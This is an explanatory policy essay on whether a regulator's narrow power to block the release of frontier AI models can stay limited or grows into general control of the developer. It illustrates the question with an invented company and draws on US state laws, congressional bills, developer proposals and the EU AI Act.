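# Can a regulator control one part of an AI developer's conduct without controlling the company?

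## What an AI developer does and what a regulator can order

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies, called developers, train them and sell access to them. For most of the technology's history, the developer alone decided when to release a model to the public. Governments have started to take part in that decision because some models can help a user break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon. A state's power over a developer is domain-limited if the law restricts it to one kind of conduct, such as releasing models with dangerous capabilities. General control is the power to direct the company's operations as a whole, whether by legal right or by pressure. People who agree that dangerous models need some outside check disagree about whether a limited power can stay limited, or whether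 a state that can hold back a company's main product will eventually run the company.

Merrow, an invented AI developer, has just finished training a new model. Before release, testers check whether the model could help someone with an ordinary biology degree make a biological weapon. The model fails because it corrects the testers' mistakes and fills in steps that textbooks leave out. An agency's only legal power over AI is to block the release of any model that fails this test until it passes, and the agency blocks this one. Merrow's engineers already write code with the new model, and a hospital chain has signed a contract for it. Merrow's terms of use forbid mass surveillance, and its chief executive writes newspaper columns attacking the government.

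The biology in this story is plausible. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products as one reason for the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

### What the block touches

Merrow trains models, which means choosing data, buying computing power and deciding which behaviour to reward. It uses models inside the company before or without releasing them (internal deployment). It guards the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who stole them could run the model. It also releases models, writes the terms of use, chooses its customers, hires and dismisses staff, and speaks in public. The agency's order concerns only one of these eight parts of Merrow's conduct, the release of models.

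How well a regulator can separate release from a developer's other conduct depends on how the law defines release. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a statute on frontier developers, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, except one who receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. If the agency's power followed that wording, Merrow's engineers could keep writing code with the blocked model and outside testers could keep examining it. The agency would not be telling Merrow whom to hire or what its chief executive may publish.

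The separation is weakest for the choice of customers. The hospitals want the model for scheduling and discharge notes, which have nothing to do with pathogens, but a block on all release stops that sale too. If the agency exempts only the hospitals, the order becomes milder, but the agency has begun to choose Merrow's customers. The agency can also influence the terms of use. Merrow's quickest way to get the block lifted may be to promise that only vetted laboratories can ask detailed questions about viruses, and if the agency accepts the promise, it has helped to write the terms. The block can even change training a little, without any order about training, if Merrow decides to remove virology papers from the data for its next model.

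### From disclosure to ownership

A block on release is one instrument among several. The table ranks them roughly by how much they take out of the company's hands.

| Power | What the state decides | What it means for Merrow |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the company must reveal, to whom and when | It publishes the failed test and may still release |
| Testing | Which tests the model undergoes, and perhaps who runs them | It hands the model to testers and may still release |
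| Release control | Whether and when users get the model, or keep it | It waits until the model passes |
| Conditions on permission | How the company must behave to get or keep permission | It may release if, say, it screens users who ask about viruses |
| Resident monitor | What outsiders may see inside the company, day by day | Inspectors work in its offices; its managers still decide |
| Seat or share with veto rights | Whether certain decisions of the board go ahead | It needs the state's consent to, say, a merger |
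| Conservatorship | What managers normally decide, for a time and a stated purpose | A state appointee runs it; shareholders keep their shares |
| Ownership | What an owner decides, with no end date | The state picks the board |

The ranking is approximate. A resident monitor who can only watch has less power over decisions than an agency that can say no, but ranks higher because the monitor sees everything and stays at the company.

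The step from release control to conditions probably deserves the most suspicion. The two powers are formally separate, but an agency that can refuse permission can usually also tell a company what would get its model approved, which gives the agency some ability to set conditions. A condition is germane if it serves the purpose for which the law requires permission. For a biological-weapons test, screening users who ask about viruses is germane, but ending the newspaper columns is not. Conditions can also give the agency the powers further down the table. If it can set any terms it likes for a release, it could require a resident inspector or a seat on the board.

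### What American law allows now

The state laws written for frontier developers are at the weak end of this ladder. California's, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The computing threshold may leave out many models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above it in the estimates that the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026.

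Suppose Merrow is over both lines. It must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon. By the day of release, Merrow must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which would include the failed test. Then it may release the model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims.

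A large developer has to comply with the framework it has published, and this duty constrains it more than the others do. If Merrow's framework promises not to release a model that fails the biology test, releasing it anyway breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company just over the $500 million revenue line, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Merrow can also change its promise, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer with a vague framework has made few specific commitments that it could violate.

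New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York text in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its main addition, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Rulemaking powers tend to grow, but the example of future rules that MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes from the statute is more reporting and publication, so new rules would probably expand disclosure.

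Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act but does not approve models. The requirement starts in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

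So none of the three laws would let an official stop Merrow's release. California may change that. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In November 2026 he published recommendations under which state officials could order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer would have to comply immediately but could ask a court to suspend the order.

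Other parts of the same package cover much more than release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists standards set by the state, with independent testing during training as well as deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their successors. Newsom's September order had also asked for advice on placing state-designated auditors inside AI laboratories, which is close to a resident monitor. All of this needs legislation, and lawmakers can introduce bills only from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

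Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the states were still acting without one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys proposals for a federal power to suspend dangerous models, none of which has become law. The White House has tried to displace the state laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. When the federal government cut off non-citizens' access to two models in June 2026, it used export controls.

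### Scope, leverage and reach

The number of parts of a company that a law affects is a poor measure of how much the law controls the company. SB 53 affects six of Merrow's eight parts. It requires reports on internal deployment, a published account of how Merrow secures its weights, a report at each release and a list of any general restrictions on use. It also bars employment contracts that silence whistleblowers, and false statements about catastrophic risk. Yet Merrow still decides whom to hire, what its terms forbid and when to release. The agency's block affects only one part, but there the agency makes the decision for Merrow.

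Scope, leverage and reach are different aspects of a regulator's power. Scope is what the law allows a regulator to order. In Merrow's case it is narrow, limited to one test and one consequence. Leverage is what a regulator can get a company to do beyond that scope because the company fears how the regulator will use its power. Reach is how much of the company's work an order changes in practice, whatever its scope.

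Leverage comes mostly from discretion and delay. Suppose a new model would earn Merrow $20 million a day. Merrow believes it has fixed the problem and is waiting for a retest, for which the law sets no deadline. An official says by phone that retests go faster when a chief executive writes fewer newspaper columns. A month's delay would cost $600 million. If Merrow thinks there is one chance in four that the official means it, ignoring the remark has an expected cost of $150 million, while dropping the columns has no financial cost. Suppose instead that the agency had five days to run the retest, after which Merrow could release the model unless it had failed again. The official could then threaten a delay costing at most $100 million, and at one chance in four the expected cost would fall to $25 million. That is still a lot to risk over a few columns, but it is a sixth of the earlier figure,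 and the deadline hardly changes the scope of the agency's power.

A state can have leverage over an AI developer without any regulatory power, as the economist Scott Wallsten argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*. His clearest example is procurement. The federal government designated the developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A customer has no authority to write a supplier's terms of use, but a large enough customer can make those terms expensive to keep, and Wallsten thinks every other developer took note. The example gives a concrete basis for the fear that release control would give the state leverage. It also means that some leverage already exists, so a new power should be judged by how much it adds.

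An order can reach into the rest of the company even when everyone acts in good faith. If Merrow has a filter ready that stops the model from answering questions about pathogens, the block delays Merrow by a week and barely affects the rest of the company. If the dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from the model's general knowledge of biology, Merrow may have to retrain the model. If the new model was going to bring in most of next year's income, the same block could force Merrow to freeze hiring and shrink its next training run. The agency's order is the same in each case, and the agency may not know which of these effects it has caused.

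General control is a matter of degree. It grows with how many parts of the company the state can steer, how reliably it can steer them, and how much the company stands to lose by refusing. Even the strong end of the ladder has no clear threshold. A conservator has to work within the purpose of the appointment, and a state that owns a company outright may leave the managers alone for years. Someone who objects that release control "amounts to" running the developer should therefore specify which decisions the state would get to make, and by what means. Replying that the statute only mentions biological weapons shows the scope of the control, but not its leverage or reach. Merrow would face the same biology test and the same power to block under a five-day retest or an open-ended review, but it would have far more reason to do as it is told under the open-ended review.

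## The case that a narrow power can stay narrow

People who think release control can stay narrow base their case on the difference between Merrow's open-ended review and its five-day retest. They think leverage comes mostly from poor drafting, so better drafting can remove most of it.

### The charge of inconsistency

Some critics think the idea of a narrow power fails in principle, before any law is drafted. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and many long-standing supporters of AI regulation took the company's side. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained on Twitter that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had called for more government oversight for years, so the complaint applied to him, and he replied in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical,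 naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026).

Wiblin argues that Andreessen's complaint reduces many questions to whether the government has more control or less. That leaves out how a government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose, all of which matter. Wiblin gives the example of a fire chief who may close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing streets at random and taking bribes to let people through, a citizen who supported the power can object without having changed their mind.

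That answers the charge of hypocrisy, since someone can consistently want tests for models that might help make a weapon and want the Pentagon to leave a supplier's terms alone. But however consistent its supporters are, a law can still give officials power that they use for other purposes. The fire chief example also makes the problem look easier than it is. Passers-by can usually tell whether a street is on fire, drivers can take another road, and a bribe is easy to recognise. An official who blocks a model may rely on a test that outsiders cannot repeat, and the developer has no other way to reach the market. The official could demand a favour in exchange for approval, and it could be as easy to deny as the cancellation of a few newspaper columns.

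Wiblin also imagines someone who thinks cities should decide on zoning, but whose mayor is blocking all new housing. He concludes, fairly, that weighing a good process against its bad results is clear thinking. But the example raises a problem for anyone drafting a permanent power, because they can't choose who will hold it.

### What a limit is made of

Six details of a statute do most to limit the power it grants. The table lists each as a question, with an answer that would strictly confine Merrow's agency to biology.

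| Element | Question for the drafter | A tight answer in Merrow's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to be true before the agency can act? | The model failed a published biology test |
| Finding | What must the agency show, and to whom? | A written account of the failure, which Merrow can read and answer |
| Remedy | What may the order do? | Stop the release of this model |
| Duration | When does the order end? | When the model passes, or after a fixed period |
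| Appeal | Who can overturn the order, and how soon? | A judge, within days |
| Separation | Does the official who gives the order also run the test? | No, an outside laboratory runs it |

These details matter because a threat works only if the official can carry it out. With a five-day deadline and a one-in-four chance that the official meant his hint about the columns, ignoring him had an expected cost of $25 million. Now suppose an outside laboratory runs the retest and the official cannot prolong the block without a failing result. To carry out his threat, he would have to persuade the laboratory to cheat. If Merrow puts the chance of that at one in fifty, the expected cost falls to $2 million, and the columns probably continue.

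Although the company and the odds are invented, every element in the table really does make it harder to use a power over biology for an unrelated purpose. This is the best argument for the narrow view, and it doesn't depend on officials being decent.

### Two developers propose rules for themselves

Two of the companies that such a law would cover published their own designs in June 2026, and they disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

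The proposal in Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The duties focus on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. A developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and would publish a review of the report.

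In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's treatment of aircraft. He argues that a model that fails to meet high safety standards should not go on sale, and that the government should be able to reverse the release if it is already on sale. He wants this power tied to the four risks and protected against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework is more tentative than his essay, presenting the power to block as a set of options and saying that policymakers could start with something lighter.

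In the fullest version, an agency could act only if the developer had not produced the required reports, its evaluator was not independent or qualified enough, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could not substitute its own opinion of the risk. It might also have to ask a court for each remedy, and it would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard. No developer could suffer for reasons unrelated to its test record or to what its models can do in the four risk areas, which would rule out the phone call about Merrow's columns.

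Still, the grounds for action are less restrictive than they look. An agency that cannot overrule a favourable evaluation can get the same result by declaring the evaluator unqualified. One available remedy for any violation is a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects it, so a late report could hold up Merrow's next model even if everybody agreed that the model was harmless. The rule of equal treatment would also be hard to enforce with so few developers to compare.

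OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) avoids most of these problems by leaving out the power to block. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not approve or forbid anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline in the statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

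Under those rules Merrow could sell the model that failed the biology test. It would have to disclose the failure, and the hospital chain might walk away, but no official could use delay as a threat because silence would count as permission. The drawback is that the public would have no protection from a developer that ignores a bad result, beyond whatever liability law provides. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that the evaluation binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out, since an overstretched agency will miss its deadlines. A developer could make that more likely by submitting several models at once. OpenAI's design therefore shows how to have testing without giving the regulator much leverage, but it includes no power to block, so it is not evidence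 that such a power can stay narrow.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have money at stake. OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws on the same risks, which would spare it separate and possibly stricter regimes. Its preferred evaluator could never hold up a product. Khan warns that if Congress displaces the state laws before CAISI's methods exist, neither would be in working order for a time. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so it could benefit from rules that make competitors do similar work, and it plans to back its proposals with substantial funding. Its proposed safeguards against favouritism would also protect a company that was in open conflict with the administration. Khan says audits and evaluations act as a tollbooth for a startup entering the frontier tier, and this applies to some degree to both companies' proposals.

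None of this refutes either proposal. Anthropic is willing to let a government block its models, a concession that a purely self-interested company might have avoided. But agreement comes easily on measures that don't let anyone stop a release. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party audits as measures that large developers and safety advocates both support.

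### Triggers and findings

The most detailed attempt in Congress to write a narrow power is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It combines reporting duties, licensed private assessors and an emergency power for the secretary of commerce. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but the new text had not been published by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The details here come from the July text.

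The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official in charge of the rules may raise that figure but not lower it, so the agency cannot extend the law to more models by regulation. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models unless Congress changes it. Anthropic proposes an annual review of the criteria and suggests switching later to thresholds based on capability. Those would match the danger more closely, but they would give the agency more to decide.

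Before suspending a model, the secretary must find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give the factual basis in writing. If the department has published relevant test methods, the secretary must apply them and include the results. A written finding limits an official in practice because a judge and the developer can check it, but how much it limits them depends on the bill's definitions. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, which could include a present risk of a disaster that is years away.

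A rival bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident instead of on a forecast of risk, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. An official would find it harder to invent an incident than to exaggerate a risk. But the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to third parties. It therefore probably would not have covered the breach of the software platform Hugging Face, which began inside a test with an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

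Proposals from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, have a similar problem. They would require the executive branch to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before ordering a company to suspend public access to a deployed model. That standard is workable for a flaw that criminals are already using to break into hospitals, but it suits biological risks badly. If Merrow's model had slipped onto the market and could walk an amateur through making a pathogen, there might be no ongoing harm to find until somebody had made one. The Council also asks for published criteria that define dangerous capabilities and distinguish a bug that a company can patch from a national emergency. Those criteria would fit Merrow's case better than the required finding would.

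A strict trigger also creates pressure for a second, looser power. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private assessors, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and immediately asked for more government tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The request is sensible as safety policy, but it shows how a narrow emergency power can lead to a broader one even when nobody has abused the first.

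### Remedies and how long they last

The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or channels, and can depend on whether the developer has certain safeguards. Merrow's hospitals could keep their scheduling software while the virology answers stayed blocked. That makes the order milder, but it also gives an official more to bargain over. The power to decide which customers a developer may serve is more useful to an official with a grudge than the power only to allow or ban a model.

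An order can also cover more than the model it names. Unless the secretary provides otherwise, it covers modified versions of that model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, Merrow could copy the dangerous model under a new name. But Merrow might well use its best model to produce training data for the next one, and in that case an order naming only that model could stop much of the company's research and affect nearly the whole firm.

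Time limits are meant to keep an emergency from becoming permanent. The secretary can issue a provisional order before completing the written finding, but that order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Merrow had no such deadline to rely on while it waited for its retest.

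The Atlantic Council proposes stricter limits than the FRONTIER Act. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence, and the government would have to send its finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act allows three days for notice to Congress. For renewal, the Act requires a new finding "based on the facts as they exist", which could be the same facts as before, and it sets no maximum number of renewals. A secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for years by repeatedly renewing a 90-day order. The Council's rule would prevent this, but it would also let an order lapse while the model was still as dangerous as on day 1, if the government had no new evidence to report.

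Neither limit does much about the first month. At $20 million a day, a 30-day order costs Merrow $600 million, the same sum that made the official's phone call so frightening. The Council's proposals were prompted by the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which kept the model offline for nineteen days. That is within the Council's limit, so an expiry date would have changed nothing. A written finding might have forced the government to explain itself, and notice to Congress would have put the explanation before people outside the executive branch, but committees led by the president's allies could choose not to act on it.

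### Appeals

An appeal limits a power only if it comes before the damage is done. Under the FRONTIER Act, Merrow could ask for a hearing as soon as it received a provisional order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days, bear the burden of justifying the order, and share the information behind it. But the secretary can pick the hearing officer. If the secretary used the full 30 days, the order could last another seven before it lapsed or a final order replaced it. In that case, Merrow would lose 37 days of sales, or $740 million, before it could begin an ordinary court challenge.

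Courts could step in earlier only for a claim that the emergency section, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. If Merrow believed that the secretary was using a valid power to punish its chief executive's columns, its complaint would not clearly fit that exception. A judge might still hear the case, because American courts are reluctant to read statutes as barring constitutional claims, but a company losing $20 million a day would not want to rely on that. Once an order is final, the court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, though that standard usually favours the agency in disputes about technical judgement.

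One of Anthropic's options reverses the starting position by requiring the agency to sue before it can impose any remedy, so the government would be the one that has to wait. This is a much stronger protection against an official who wants to make trouble, but if the agency is right, a dangerous model stays on sale during the lawsuit. Anthropic therefore suggests either fast-tracked lawsuits or provisional measures in cases of imminent catastrophe, with the measures reversed after a set period unless a court upholds them. Much depends on the length of that period, which Anthropic leaves open. A week would give an official little to threaten with, but two months would restore most of the official's leverage over the company.

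### Who tests and who gives the order

Separating the tester from the person who gives the order protected Merrow most in the earlier calculation, and existing proposals handle that separation least well.

The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to conduct safety reviews and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, to enforce restrictions only after CAISI issues a written finding. But both agencies answer to the Commerce secretary, who could pressure CAISI as easily as the bureau. The Council notes that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, which would make it even harder for CAISI to resist. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a ban, so the thresholds for review should not depend on voluntary disclosures.

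SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House's June executive order put an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, in charge of evaluating risks, whereas OpenAI wants the civilian scientists at CAISI to do it. The NSA has the advantage of being independent of the commerce secretary, but the benchmarks it uses to decide which models count are classified. A developer therefore cannot see its score to dispute it, and cannot easily show that a competitor with a similar model was treated better.

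The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors to keep the regulator's power narrow. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would assess it at least every six months. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. But the secretary could also act without a referral, and even against an assessor's opinion. Anthropic's version would keep the power narrower, because the agency could act only on listed violations.

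Private assessors also have reason to please both the developer, which chooses them, and the government, because an under secretary appointed by the secretary can revoke their licences. The bill addresses this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and with listed grounds for revocation, including that models the assessor verified turned out to be inadequately safe. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. Khan leaves the choice between private and government assessors to policymakers, but notes that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It would probably be more independent of the industry, but it would bring back the problem of who controls the tester.

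The bill's standard gives assessors a lot of discretion. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could agree on every test result for Merrow's model and still disagree about whether better hospital scheduling is worth a small chance of an epidemic.

### Europe's enacted version

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a regulator to take a model off the market. The European Commission enforces the Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

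The powers form a rough sequence. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information, but it must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The office can bring in independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission request measures ranging from compliance with the act to restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. Although these are called requests, a company that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

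This sequence keeps the Commission focused on the model and requires the Commission to explain its actions along the way. The four articles don't let it choose a company's managers or approve its budget. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 93 sets fewer conditions on the harshest measures than on milder ones. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the next item on the list, which covers restriction and recall, does not repeat that condition. A court could fix this by requiring proportionality. The article also sets no expiry date for the measures. And because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the same institution tests the model, orders the remedy and sets the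 fine.

Europe's trigger is also wider than those in the American proposals. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A company under investigation can offer commitments to reduce such a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If Merrow offered to screen users who ask about viruses, few people would object. But a risk to "society as a whole" could arguably cover how a model answers questions about an election, and a company facing a recall might concede a lot on that subject to end the investigation. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether it would accept such an offer.

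### Other powers and later laws

Even if a release control is perfectly drafted, the state keeps all its other powers over the same company. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's emergency section would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground by any other means would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

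This may be the most valuable clause in the bill for the narrow view, because it would take away leverage the government already has. A president who wanted a dangerous model off the market would have to use the procedure with the finding, the time limit and the hearing. But the clause depends on the stated reason. An official could restrict a model by citing the risk that foreigners might use it, or cancel a contract by citing an unreliable supplier, without mentioning imminent catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether imminent catastrophe was the real reason, and the official has every incentive to leave no evidence that it was.

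Congress could also widen the power later, and Amodei expects that it may need to. He calls the aviation model right for now, but writes that the most powerful systems may soon look more like weaponisable nuclear material, which could require more aggressive measures than he proposes. OpenAI likewise wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities as risks emerge. If they are right about the technology, the four listed risks and the limited remedies are a first version, and a later Congress, facing dangers that look worse, will decide how many of the limits to keep.

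## The case that a narrow power becomes general

A later Congress could loosen the limits on a release control, but many critics think the limits would fail even if Congress never changed them. An official can stretch the words of the statute, or ask for unrelated favours in exchange for permission. Doing its first job well may give even an honest agency reasons to take on another. A statute written to prevent one of these problems can easily allow the others.

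### Elastic words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focuses on the terms used by people who worry about AI risk, such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), published after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he says he cannot imagine a regulatory system built on these terms that a would-be despot would not abuse. He compares such a law to handing a future leader "a fully loaded bazooka". An official could call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs are misguided, a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk for refusing a government order because of its own sense of right and wrong.

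Some precedents support Patel's view. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 power meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware, and with a 1950s statute meant to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. The National Security Agency used the Patriot Act of 2001 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that some might be relevant to a future investigation. Patel expects a law written for AI to be even more tempting to use this way, because AI is what a government will most want to control.

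The best reply is that a statute can define those terms precisely. The casualty and damage figures in California's SB 53 can't honestly be read to cover an opinion about tariffs. An official at Merrow's agency who disliked the model's views on trade would have to claim that the model had failed a test about pathogens. So Patel's argument is strong against a law that leaves its main terms open, but weaker the closer the law's trigger is to a measurement.

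The phone records example is harder to answer. "Relevant" is an ordinary legal word, and a court had approved the programme. But the court order was secret, so hardly anyone who might have challenged the government's reading knew about it. The example is therefore more of a reason to worry about the classified benchmarks in the White House's June order than about a test that Merrow can read and dispute.

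Patel also lists ways for a president to press a company without any AI law. Besides procurement, a president can use permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. A power designed for AI companies would probably be easier to use, as he says, but how much easier depends on how Congress writes it.

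Patel accepts that some regulation may be inevitable and that coordination between companies could reduce some risks. He would rather ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and restrict what the government itself may do with AI. He points out that free societies dealt with the weapons of the industrial revolution this way, without taking control of industry in general. Such bans work well for crimes that punishment deters and whose damage is limited. They do little about Merrow's model, because making a biological weapon is already illegal and the police usually arrive after somebody has tried. Enforcing a ban on uses also requires detecting them, perhaps by monitoring what people ask the model, and Patel fears mass monitoring.

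He thinks his real disagreement with people who want state control is about how many companies will be able to build the most powerful systems. He expects that many will. He agrees that private control would be unacceptable if a single company had a lead nobody could close and might be able to use it to take over the world.

### What a permission is worth

If a company cannot sell its product without an official's approval, the official can seek favours without stretching the wording of the law. Loesel (2026) made this argument in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, when the White House was considering reviews of models before release. The first condition for approval might be guardrails against building cyber weapons, but a later administration might ask the developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal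 policy.

Loesel's main example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments and registration for public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model fitted what the government calls "core socialist values", which turned a light registration requirement into a licence and gave them a veto over what models may output. But the Chinese state also controls the press and the courts, so the case mainly shows what happens to a registry when no independent judge can object.

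Loesel's alternative is voluntary testing by CAISI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. Within weeks, voluntary arrangements looked less safe. The June order was also voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the order's review framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Next Web (2026) reported that the administration had pressed OpenAI to limit a launch to roughly 20 approved partners. A voluntary arrangement has no legal force, but it also places no legal limit on what the government can request, and a company that fears the consequences of refusing may treat a request as an order.

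An article from the libertarian Cato Institute similarly objects that the executive can take a model off the market without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or facing an appeal. It also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cooperating could mean fixing a security flaw or dropping a restriction on military use. In September Michael said he hoped the government would not take ownership stakes in AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. This suggests he doesn't want the state to run them, but an official who holds that view could still use export controls to pressure them.

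Cato warns about release control in its article, but it argues just as much for a statute that would define and limit the government's powers over AI companies.

Suppose Merrow has grown, and its newest model would earn $2 billion a month. (All the figures here are invented.) An official threatens to block the model unless Merrow grants an unrelated favour. A court would take three months to rule, which would cost Merrow $6 billion in sales. Merrow also sees a 20% chance of losing a further twelve months, perhaps because the court defers to the agency. Its expected loss, in billions of dollars, is

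6 + 0.2 × 24 = 10.8

A company that cared only about money would concede up to $10.8 billion to avoid the block. Now suppose that an order lapses after one month unless the agency has proved its case, and that the chance of losing another twelve months falls to 5%. The expected loss becomes

2 + 0.05 × 24 = 3.2

The better rules remove about 70% of the official's leverage. Slightly more than half of the reduction comes from the shorter wait, and the rest from the better odds.

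Both figures assume that the official would certainly carry out the threat. If Merrow puts the chance at one in four, as it did with the phone call about the newspaper columns, the figures fall to $2.7 billion and $0.8 billion.

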